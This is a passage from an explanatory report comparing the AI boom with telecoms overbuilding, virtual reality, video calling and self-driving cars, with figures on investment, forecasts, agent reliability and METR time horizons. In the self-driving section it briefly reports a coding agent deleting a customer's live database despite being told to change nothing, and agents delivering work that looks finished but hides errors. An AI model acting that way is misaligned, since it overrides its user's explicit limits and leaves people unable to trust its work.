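- **Memory chips.** Data centres compete with ordinary computers for them. Shares in Micron, a large maker, nearly quadrupled in three months and then lost more than half their value.
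- **Local opposition.** Voters in the November midterm elections backed limits on data centres, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, links the vote to a fall of more than 10% in the Nasdaq share index from its peak. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, cites research showing that data centres raise electricity prices, and raise them more for households than for businesses.

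These obstacles make it harder to overbuild as quickly as the telecoms companies did. They also leave some buyers with expensive chips they cannot switch on, AI's closest equivalent to dark fibre.

### The argument over a bubble

By late November the seven largest American technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in six weeks, according to AFP in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Wall Street Journal* reports the columnist James Mackintosh's view that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has burst, and that nobody can yet tell whether a larger AI bubble is deflating too.

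People who doubt that AI is a bubble point out that customers are using what the companies build. In March, Nicholas Mersch, a fund analyst quoted by Investing News Network, contrasted this with the dot-com years. In the third quarter, revenue at Amazon's cloud business grew 39% from a year earlier, and Microsoft's cloud platform Azure grew 48%. Nobody could have shown similar growth for fibre in 2001. The largest builders are also very profitable, unlike many of the companies that failed in 2001, and Croucher notes that even the European Central Bank (ECB) finds their earnings have broadly kept pace with expectations.

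Heavy current use is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because companies build for future demand. Internet traffic was growing tenfold a year in 1996, just before the worst overbuilding began. Telecoms investors correctly saw that people wanted the internet but overestimated how long the growth would last. An AI company takes the same risk when it sees usage multiply for two years and orders chips for a third such year.

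A glut could also come from better technology. Most of the excess in fibre came from equipment that made each strand carry a hundred times more data, and AI developers are trying to get similar gains from their chips. Meta told investors that it expects its Muse model to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Customers would then have to use the model about ten times as much to keep the same chips busy. If they used it only three times as much, Meta would need less than a third of the computing per customer that it needs now.

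The strongest worry is debt. Croucher reports that the ECB warned that a boom financed by borrowing can end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. The Next Web's *The Fed can’t agree on how worried to be* reports a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 financial crisis did. Fakti.bg reports that companies might spend up to $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030, while revenue forecasts are at most $3.6 trillion. Infrastructure can earn money after 2030, so the gap doesn't prove a loss, but it means that lenders are relying on revenue from years when today's chips will be old.

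### How long the equipment lasts

Fibre laid too early could still be used when demand arrived, because the glass lasts for decades and new electronics at each end made the old strands more useful. AI chips have a much shorter useful life. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of 7 to 40 years. Chips may become uncompetitive in less than six years if newer ones do much more work for the same electricity.

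If AI demand took seven years to catch up with capacity, the time calculated for fibre, nearly all the servers bought in 2026 would be out of use by then and would need replacing. The buildings and power connections would remain, and these make up about a third of the investment if it is divided as Alphabet's is.

Because servers have short lives, a glut of them would also end sooner. Suppose companies had twice the servers they needed, stopped buying more and retired a sixth of the original stock each year. The excess would be gone after three years, even if demand did not grow. Fibre was not retired this quickly, which helps explain why its prices were still falling four years after the crash began.

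### What a crash would do to the dates

The railway and fibre crashes did not hold back use of either technology for long. British railways' total revenue fell by about 4% in 1849 but passed its earlier peak the next year, and American internet traffic kept growing while the companies carrying it failed. A bankrupt company's network usually passes to a new owner, who paid less for it and can charge less. An AI data centre costs more to run than a fibre cable, mainly because of electricity, but a buyer who got the chips cheaply would keep running them as long as customers paid more than the running cost. A fall in AI share prices is therefore a poor reason to push back a forecast of adoption by many years.

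Streaming video, the main use in the telecoms case, arrived seven to twelve years after the crash began. Streaming also needed home broadband and film licences, so the crash did not cause the delay. Once those were in place, the low price of long-distance bandwidth probably helped.

Forecasts of AI's capabilities are more exposed to a crash, because larger training runs need new money each year. If a crash froze budgets, so that the computing used in the largest runs grew by 40% a year instead of fivefold, each year of the freeze would delay reaching a given level of computing by about 0.8 years. If spending then resumed its old growth, a two-year freeze would delay progress by about 1.6 years. A freeze as long as the fibre industry's lean decade would delay it by about eight years, although better algorithms could make up part of the delay.

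## Virtual reality

British railways and American fibre networks kept gaining users after their investors lost money. In virtual reality (VR), by contrast, companies kept investing billions of dollars a year while the number of headsets they sold fell. A VR headset puts a small display in front of each eye and redraws the picture as the head moves, so the wearer seems to be inside the scene. An engineer had a working headset in 1968. Companies tried and failed to sell headsets to the public in the early 1990s, then tried again from 2012. Sales have been falling since about 2021.

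### Three waves

Ivan Sutherland, a computer scientist at Harvard, described his headset in a 1968 paper. A mechanical arm fixed to the ceiling measured where the wearer was looking, and a computer redrew a wire-frame object, such as a cube, to match, so that it seemed to float in the room. Gwern points out that people had already clearly foreseen VR in the 1950s, before the internet and long before computers or screens could produce it.

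Jaron Lanier's company VPL Research began selling headsets in the late 1980s. Its EyePhone cost about $9,400, and the buyer also needed graphics computers that cost far more. The British firm Virtuality began putting headsets in arcades in about 1991, with machines priced at tens of thousands of dollars. It was insolvent by 1997. Nintendo cut the price to $180 with the Virtual Boy in 1995 by leaving out most of what made VR interesting. The device stood on a table, showed everything in red and black, and did not respond when the player's head turned. Nintendo sold fewer than 800,000 and dropped it within a year.

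In 2012 Palmer Luckey, then 19, raised $2.4 million from the public to develop the Oculus Rift. Facebook agreed to buy his company for about $2 billion in March 2014, two years before the company had a consumer product. The finished Rift went on sale in 2016 for $599 and needed a powerful PC. The Quest, released in 2019, worked without a separate computer, so it is a fair choice for the first usable product, 51 years after Sutherland's demonstration. Its successor, the Quest 2, went on sale for $299 in October 2020 and is still the best-selling VR headset. Apple released its first headset, the Vision Pro, in 2024 for $3,499. Analysts estimate that it shipped a few hundred thousand that year.

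### The forecasts of 2016

The first consumer Rift prompted a round of market forecasts. Most of them also covered augmented reality (AR), which adds computer images to the wearer's view of the real world. Goldman Sachs' *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016) projected an $80 billion market by 2025, about the size of the market for desktop PCs. The research firms IDC and Digi-Capital were even more optimistic. Deloitte (2016) was cautious, calling VR a "billion dollar niche" for people who already spent heavily on video games.

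| Forecaster | Forecast made in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | About 2.5 million VR headsets sold in 2016 | About 1.4 million, plus some 5 million holders for phones |
| IDC | 110 million VR and AR headsets a year by 2020 | About 6 million |
| Digi-Capital | $120 billion of VR and AR revenue in 2020 | About $12 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 125 million VR and AR headsets a year by 2025 | About 7 million |

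The outcomes are market researchers' estimates. The last is calculated from Omdia's *XR Headwear Market Set for Growth From 2027* (2026), which forecasts 6.2 million units for 2026, a 12% decline. Even Deloitte's modest forecast was too high unless phone holders count as headsets. *Nearly 6 Million Wired VR Headsets Could Ship in 2016, Analyst Says* (Hamilton, 2016) reported a forecast of that year's shipments for wired headsets alone that was about four times too high.

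Goldman Sachs forecast VR sales by analogy. It drew its forecast on the same chart as the early sales of smartphones and tablets, and assumed that headsets would spread far more slowly than either. The forecast was still about 18 times too high. The products on its charts (smartphones, tablets, notebooks, desktops and televisions) had all succeeded, so even a forecast of slower growth than a smartphone's assumed that headsets would take off.

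The analysts also gave a range, from $182 billion if headsets became a general computing platform down to $23 billion if progress disappointed. The low case included $15 billion of hardware, slightly more than game consoles earned at the time. Actual hardware revenue in 2025 was probably nearer $3 billion to $4 billion, so the result was below all three of Goldman's cases, even though they differed by a factor of eight. This estimate is based on the 2025 revenue of Facebook's VR division, about $2.2 billion, and assumes that rival headsets sold at similar prices. Facebook made between 58% and 72% of the headsets shipped in the last three quarters of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026).

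In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, set a larger goal: he wanted a billion people in VR, though he gave no date. When he renamed the company Meta in October 2021, he hoped that the "metaverse", a set of shared virtual worlds, would reach a billion people within a decade. Meta had sold about 20 million Quest headsets by early 2023, according to a leaked internal presentation.

### What Meta spent

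Meta reports its VR and AR business separately, as Reality Labs. In the table below, the figures for 2019 to 2021 are from Meta (2022), those for 2022 and 2023 from Meta's results for 2023, and those for 2024 and 2025 from Meta (2026). The forecasts are from the third-quarter results that Meta (2026) released in October.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
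| 2020 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 2.2 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| 2026 (forecast) | | 18–19 |
| 2027 (forecast) | | about 15 |

Meta's Reality Labs lost $88 billion from 2019 to 2025, on revenue of $12 billion. Losses in the first nine months of 2026 bring the total to about $101 billion. Sims (2026), in *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026*, also gives a figure of $88 billion, but for the period from late 2020 to the middle of 2026. Revenue has been flat since 2021, while the yearly loss has almost doubled.

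VR accounts for only part of the sum. UploadVR's *Meta CFO* says much of it is for research on AR glasses, which Meta hopes will eventually replace phones. Reality Labs also includes Meta's smart glasses, which look like ordinary glasses but have a camera, speakers and an AI assistant.

### Where headsets stand in late 2026

Reality Labs took in $443 million in the third quarter, 6% less than a year earlier. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) attributes the fall to lower Quest sales. Growing smart glasses sales partly offset the drop, according to IT之家's *Meta 调整 VR 硬件优先级* (2026).

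Market researchers agree that headset sales are falling but disagree on how fast. Counterpoint Research reports that VR shipments fell 18% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. The figures in IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) imply a fall of about 23% for virtual and mixed reality headsets together. Omdia's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in 1H26* (2026) counts 1.9 million units in the first half of the year, including glasses that work as a wearable screen. Its figures imply that headset shipments excluding those glasses fell by about half. Omdia's forecast of 6.2 million units for the full year now looks too high, since meeting it would require second-half shipments to exceed those of 2025 by about 9%.

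Shipments of the Quest fell 42% in 2025, although IT-Online's *Smart glasses redefine XR market* (2026) reports IDC's finding that shipments of "extended reality" devices grew 44% that year. Most of those devices were smart glasses with no display, so headlines about the growth can easily mislead readers about virtual reality.

Meta has cut back accordingly. In January 2026 it closed three of its VR game studios and announced the end of its virtual meeting rooms. It later put its main virtual world, Horizon Worlds, into maintenance mode. GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3* reports that Zuckerberg told investors in October that Meta will ship new VR devices only when it has "major breakthroughs". Its next device, a $1,299.99 pair of VR glasses wired to a separate computing unit, is due in spring 2027. Meta describes the glasses as a different product for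 a different market, according to *What Meta VR Glasses Mean for the Future of Quest* (Hayden, 2026). Zuckerberg still expects VR to lead to everyday holographic glasses, but he is giving AI priority.

### Cost, neglect or discomfort

People who worked on VR disagree about why it has taken so long. Lanier has blamed the cost of components. Prices in the early 1990s support his explanation, and so does the eventual solution. Smartphone makers bought small, sharp screens and motion sensors in such volumes that headset makers could get them cheaply. Phone screens were not quite good enough when engineers tried to build a headset from them in about 2011, but they were good enough a year or two later.

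In a remark quoted by Gwern, Luckey says that someone could have built the Rift in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, or in mid-2008 for about $500, but "nobody was paying attention to that". This is plausible for the first Rift, a developer kit with a coarse screen that blurred when the wearer moved. The consumer version also needed a sharper, faster screen and a way to track the head's position as well as its direction, which suppliers could not provide in 2008. A developer kit four years earlier might have brought the consumer product forward by a few years, but neglect can't explain the decades of delay before 2007.

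Nausea held headsets back as well. It comes largely from delay between a head movement and the matching change in the picture:

error in the picture (degrees) = speed of head (degrees per second) × delay (seconds)

A person glancing sideways can easily turn their head at 100 degrees a second. If the headset takes a tenth of a second to respond, the scene lags 10 degrees behind, and what the person sees doesn't match the motion their inner ear senses. At a fiftieth of a second, the usual target for a modern headset, the lag is 2 degrees, and software can remove much of that by predicting the movement. Some people still feel ill when they walk through a virtual world while sitting on a sofa, because their inner ear senses no walking, however short the delay.

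Cost, neglect and delay explain much of what happened to virtual reality in the 1990s but little of what happened in the 2020s. The Quest 3 and the cheaper 3S have better screens and processors than the Quest 2, and the 3S sold for $299. Omdia's analysts say the two "failed to drive a major upgrade cycle" or to widen the audience much. Price now matters in a different way. Meta sold the Quest cheaply and accepted the losses. When it raised prices in 2026 because memory chips had become more expensive, the increase pushed an already weak market down further, according to Counterpoint Research.

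The best evidence about owners comes from Meta's internal documents. Those reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2022 showed that more than half of Quest headsets were out of use six months after purchase. The leaked 2023 presentation showed that recent buyers used their headsets less than the early enthusiasts did. So the problem was getting worse as Meta moved beyond its first customers, when an S-curve should steepen.

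Weight and inconvenience probably account for some of this. A Quest 3 weighs about half a kilogram and cuts its wearer off from the room. Omdia finds that buyers of display glasses accept a less immersive picture for a lighter device. A lack of content is a weaker explanation, because Meta spent years paying for expensive games. According to Road to VR's *Meta CTO*, Andrew Bosworth, who runs Reality Labs, says the games satisfied people who already liked VR games, but that Meta had not "built the right thing" for everyone else.

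Karpf, in *Liner Notes*, goes further and argues that VR's promoters keep improving the supply of something for which there is little demand. He calls this the "Field of Dreams Fallacy", after the film in which a farmer builds a baseball field believing that players will come. In 2021 he wrote that within five years Zuckerberg's metaverse would either be real or be a huge and costly mistake, and he admitted that people might one day laugh at his scepticism. Five years later, the spending cuts and shipment figures support his scepticism.

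Some demand remains. Counterpoint Research describes orders from companies and governments as resilient, and Meta's in-app purchases grew 13% in a year. But headset makers have not found a reason for most people to put one on every day.

### The Picturephone

The history of video calling suggests that virtual reality could still have a market despite its repeated failures. AT&T showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began selling the service in Pittsburgh in 1970. A set cost $160 a month, roughly $1,300 in today's money, with only half an hour of calls included. The company expected a million sets to be in use by 1980, but subscribers peaked at a few hundred, and AT&T gave up within the decade. Its $1,500 videophone for ordinary telephone lines, launched in 1992, also failed.

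By then the Picturephone was a standard example of engineers misreading the public. As Gwern recalls, people explained in all seriousness that nobody wanted to put on make-up before answering the telephone. In 2012 he watched his aunt use FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, to talk to her daughter half a continent away. In April 2020, with much of the world confined to home, Zoom counted 300 million participants in its meetings each day, up from 10 million in December. (Someone who joined five meetings counted five times.)

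The demand had been there, but the product of 1970 could not meet it, mainly because there was nobody to call. Suppose a city has a million telephones and 450 Picturephones, spread at random, and a subscriber regularly speaks to 50 people. The expected number of those 50 who can see the caller is

50 × 450 / 1,000,000 = 0.02

Real subscribers were firms that could equip several offices at once, so they did better than this, but not by enough. FaceTime avoided the problem because its users had already bought phones with cameras for other reasons, and calls cost nothing extra.

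How much a failure reveals about demand therefore depends on how good the product was. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster starts out thinking a mass market for VR is as likely to exist as not. A product as poor as the Virtual Boy would have a 95% chance of failing if the market exists and a 99% chance if it doesn't, so its failure raises the probability of no market from 50% to only 51%. A cheap and competent headset might have a 40% chance of failing if the market exists and a 95% chance if it doesn't, so its failure raises the probability of no market to about 70%. On this reasoning, the failures before 2016 provide almost no evidence about demand. The decline of the Quest provides much more, although a forecaster who thinks half a kilogram is still too heavy would replace the 40% with a higher figure and learn less.

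The Picturephone doesn't show that VR will succeed either. People remember it because video calling eventually worked, while many other failed products never came back. AT&T also expected video to become a normal part of telephone calls, but most calls are still voice only. Forty years passed between the Pittsburgh launch and FaceTime, so even a correct forecast in 1970 of what people wanted would have been of little use to an investor.

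### Who compares AI with VR

Brooks puts large language models, the systems behind chatbots, last in a line of technologies that drew great excitement, including expert systems, molecular nanotechnology, IBM's Watson, blockchain and the metaverse. He argues that extraordinary hype is much more common than extraordinary technology, so hype should not persuade anyone, though he does not claim that AI is useless. On Seth's Blog, Godin asks whether AI is like email or like a VR headset, and points out that someone who puts off learning to use AI is also betting on the answer.

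Karpf made an early version of the comparison in a 2021 post, which grouped AI with blockchain and the metaverse as three projects whose supporters were all announcing the next era of the internet. He wondered whether the industry just wanted to change the subject after years of bad publicity. ChatGPT came out the following year. His doubts held up for the metaverse but not for AI, although the way promoters talked had made the two look similar to him.

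In 2024 the technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote that hundreds of millions of people had tried ChatGPT but most had not come back, the same problem that the Quest had faced.

Other writers reject the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about fast change but class AI with electricity and the internet. The journalist Casey Newton argued in late 2024 that critics who dismiss AI as fake ignore how many people use it and pay for it. Zuckerberg has in effect rejected the comparison too, by moving money from VR to AI. Thubron's *Zuckerberg's metaverse dream is collapsing after billions in losses* quotes him on the possibility of "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" on AI, which he thought was a smaller risk than spending too little. His view offers little reassurance because he also approved the spending on Reality Labs, though he has more experience than most people of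 a product without regular users.

### Repeat use, paid use and use without subsidy

Products that lasted differed from VR in whether people kept using them, paid for them, and would still use them at a price that covered their cost.

People who use AI tend to keep using it. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, about 87% of the workers who used generative AI for their job in the second quarter of 2026 had done so in the past week, whereas fewer than half of Quest headsets were still in use after six months. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey figure covers only people who still call themselves users, while the headset figure covers everyone who bought one. But the share of workers using AI at all rose for most of two years, which would be hard to explain if most people who tried it gave up.

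OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this. Chief executive Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. In a paper that year, Deming and researchers at OpenAI counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 each. They also found that people who had signed up early were sending more messages than before, the reverse of what happened with the Quest's newer customers. No outside auditor checks these numbers, and a weekly user may have asked only one question. If later surveys confirm the fall in use at work in August 2026, it would be the first real sign of AI users behaving like headset owners.

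People and firms also pay for AI. In Ramp's data, more than half of American businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. In November 2025 Altman expected OpenAI to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion, about nine times what Reality Labs took in during 2025. OpenAI's rival Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026. Both companies' sales had been multiplying every year, so these figures go out of date within months.

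These revenue figures are unaudited, while Meta, as a listed company, has to publish audited accounts every year. Annualised revenue usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, which overstates what a growing company sold over the past year. If sales rise steadily from $1 billion a month to $2 billion over a year, the annualised figure at the end is $24 billion, but the company has sold only about $18 billion. Some of the revenue also comes from start-ups that resell AI models and pay for them with investors' cash, so not all of it is evidence of satisfied final customers.

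The evidence on subsidy is much less favourable. Press reports in late 2025 put the share of ChatGPT's users who pay at about 5%. At $20 a month, the standard price at the time, that comes to

0.05 × $20 = $1 a month for the average user

Business customers, advertising or investors have to cover whatever OpenAI spends beyond that dollar to answer an average person's questions. According to press accounts, OpenAI told shareholders that it lost $7.8 billion from operations in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $4.3 billion. That is a loss of about $1.80 for each dollar of sales, compared with $8.70 for Reality Labs in 2025.

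Much of OpenAI's loss came from developing new models, and it could cut that spending without shutting down its current ones. The relevant cost is what a company spends to run a model for a customer, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes audited figures for it. When Meta raised the price of its headsets, shipments fell. If investors become less generous and AI companies have to raise prices or restrict free use, the number of weekly users will probably fall too, and the size of that fall will partly show how much of the demand depended on the subsidy.

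### Claims that could still go the way of VR

VR games sell, and companies buy headsets for training and design. But the larger claims failed, namely that headsets would be the next general computing platform or that, as a report commissioned by Meta suggested in 2023, the metaverse would add $760 billion to American output by 2035. AI could follow the same path. Hundreds of millions of people may go on using it indefinitely to draft letters and write code, while full automation, in which AI does entire jobs without supervision, keeps being delayed.

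ChatGPT's user numbers are weak evidence of whether AI will fulfill that promise. A person who asks a chatbot for help can notice a mistake and try again, but an employer who removes that person has to trust the system with every case, including unusual ones. Better evidence would be firms that buy an AI system to do a whole job, renew the contract at full price a year or two later, and have no staff correcting its work. Pilot projects and impressive demonstrations are also weak evidence, since VR had both for decades.

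Forecasters have been missing dates for human-level AI for longer than they have for VR. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Like the failure of the Virtual Boy, his missed forecast is weak evidence, because the computers of 1985 were far too slow by almost any estimate. Cheap hardware reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing speed only in about 2025, and on the higher of Cotra's estimates developers are still many orders of magnitude short of the computing they need for training. If Moravec's figure is roughly right, missed forecasts from now on will be as informative as the decline of the Quest. Someone who prefers Cotra's higher estimates can keep discounting missed forecasts for decades on the grounds that the hardware is still inadequate.

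## Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars, like VR headsets, impressed people in demonstrations for decades before there was a product. People in several American cities now use them as taxis every day, although these trips are still a tiny share of all driving.

### From a German motorway to a taxi service

In 1987 a five-tonne Mercedes van steered itself along an empty stretch of motorway near Munich at up to 96 km/h. Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the city's military university, had fitted it with cameras and computers. In 1995 one of his later cars travelled about 1,700 km between Munich and Denmark and did about 95% of the driving.

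In November 2007 the American military research agency DARPA held its Urban Challenge, a 60-mile race through the streets of a closed air base in California. Driverless cars had to obey traffic law among other moving vehicles, and six of the eleven finalists finished. According to Brooks, this race was when the public began to think such cars might be practical. Google hired several of the competitors and started its own project in 2009. Brooks rode in one of its cars in 2012, onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office.

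Google's project became the company Waymo in 2016. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. If that was the first usable product, it came 33 years after Dickmanns's van, 13 years after the Urban Challenge and 8 years after Brooks's ride.

### The forecasts for 2020

Between 2015 and 2017, people who ran car companies and self-driving projects expected the remaining work to take two to five years.

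| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project: his team aims to ensure that his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence in four and a half years | Waymo's public service opened a year after that, in one metropolitan area |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk of Tesla: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides, in June 2025, had an employee on board |
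| August 2016 | Ford: cars without steering wheels or pedals in taxi service by 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer of Lyft: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Human drivers still gave nearly all of them |
| November 2017 | General Motors: a large robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 |

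The setbacks included two serious accidents. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

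### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, still owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities in total, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas. In October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and hail a car. Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet sizes, but Brooks writes that it has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

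The best public data come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Rides for the whole quarter were 3% below the previous quarter. Waymo had stopped using freeways for over two months, and rides picked up only after it resumed at the end of July. Its cars carried no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove.

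Waymo's rivals in America are much smaller. Tesla runs robotaxis in Austin, and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox has carried passengers in Las Vegas since September 2025. The closest competitor in size is Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese company Baidu, which reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Pony.ai, another Chinese company, planned to have 3,000 vehicles by the end of 2026.

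Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, so Waymo accounted for about 0.04% of the total. If it keeps growing by 50% a year, its share will still be only about 4% in 11 years.

### Why one good drive proves little

A demonstration has to work once, on a route and a day that the engineers choose. A service has to work nearly every time, on whatever route the customer wants. The difference is easiest to see for a task made of many steps, each of which has to go right:

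chance of finishing = p^n

Here p is the chance of getting one step right and n is the number of steps. The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that one mistake ruins the task.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that gets 99% of steps right looks excellent in a ten-step demonstration but fails most 100-step jobs. To succeed as often on a job ten times as long, it has to make about a tenth as many mistakes per step.

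Most of the mistakes self-driving cars still make come from situations that are individually rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual event, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. The car would then meet an unusual event about once every 1,000 miles. A 20-mile demonstration would have a 2% chance of including one, but a fleet that drove as far as Waymo's did in California last quarter would meet about 33,000. Teaching the car to handle one kind would prepare it for only one in 10,000 of the unusual events it meets.

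Rare failures also take a long time to measure. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers, whose rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night would have needed over 12 years to drive that far. Waymo's California fleet now does it in about two, but Waymo could collect evidence this quickly only after it had a large service.

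Waymo put its cars into service before they could handle every situation. When a car gets stuck, it stops and a person helps it remotely. This happened 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. Over the same period Waymo reported 201 collisions, counting any contact however minor, or one every 166,000 miles. The cars needed help about 800 times as often as they were in a collision. A system that can recognise trouble and stop safely can go on sale at a far lower level of reliability than it would otherwise need.

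### Karpathy's nines

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, led the computer-vision team for Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he expected a decade of AI agents rather than a year of them. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Willison (2025) notes that Karpathy meant a demanding version, something like an employee or intern whom a company would hire.

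Engineers count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Karpathy called self-driving a "march of nines" in which each additional nine takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine. By his account, his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years, or roughly one every two years.

If today's agents are 90% reliable and a job requires 99.999%, they need four more nines, which would take about seven to ten years at the same pace. Karpathy also bases his estimate of a decade on his view that agents lack abilities that an intern has, such as remembering what they learned last week, and that researchers will need years to supply them.

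Brooks puts more weight on the difficulty of getting a technology to work at scale, which he says is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. On a recent ride in San Francisco, a Waymo dropped him off somewhere other than his house, even though he spent over 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

His argument applies only partly to AI agents. Waymo needs cars, depots and permission from regulators for each area, while a software company can offer an agent to every customer on the same day. But customer support and unusual requests will still grow with the number of users. Agents also share a risk illustrated by Waymo's freeway pause. Because thousands of copies run the same software, a flaw in one can mean restricting all of them.

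### When mistakes are cheap

The main objection to Karpathy's comparison is that a crash can kill someone, while a programmer can usually delete bad code and try again. Suppose a person gives an agent a job that would take them T hours. They spend c hours checking the result and do the whole job themselves if it is wrong. With a success rate of p, the agent saves them time on average if

c < p × T

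OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success rate in October at 46% for research tasks that take a person two to four hours. A taxi company couldn't operate at that rate, but handing an agent a three-hour research task still saves time on average if checking the result takes less than about 1.4 hours.

Agents can also correct themselves. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches nine in ten of its mistakes is effectively 99.9% reliable per step. It finishes a 100-step task 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it catches none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, attributes much of the recent progress to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. A car has less opportunity to correct itself, because it may have only a second to notice an error.

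The objection is weaker when mistakes are hard to see. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, citing OpenAI's findings, reports that work that looks finished can contain errors a person needs substantial effort to correct. Checking then takes much longer, and c can easily exceed p × T.

It fails altogether when an agent can do damage before anyone checks. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. He restored the data, but nobody can take back leaked personal records. Karpathy cited such leaks as a reason why serious programming resembles driving. Even ordinary software errors can be expensive. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. By 2026 autonomous agents had also been behind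 several high-profile hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

An employer can therefore use unreliable agents early for work that is easy to check and undo. Running a payment system unattended is more like driving, and Karpathy's nines are a better guide for timing that kind of work.

### METR's time horizons

METR has the best-known data on how agents' success falls as tasks get longer. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Then it has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified notation, the curve is

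p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed.

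Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the growth in models' 50% horizons. The model behind the original ChatGPT had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

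Since 2019, horizons have doubled about every seven months, which is a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Forecasters have underestimated this growth. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that by March this guess already felt much too low.

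METR's trend has the same form as Karpathy's march of nines. If an agent's risk of failure is small and spread evenly over a task, a tenfold longer horizon cuts failures on a task of fixed length to a tenth, which adds one nine. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at one doubling every seven months, which is almost exactly Karpathy's pace at Tesla. At the rate METR has found more recently, one doubling every four months, each nine would take 13 months, and four nines would take a little over four years instead of eight.

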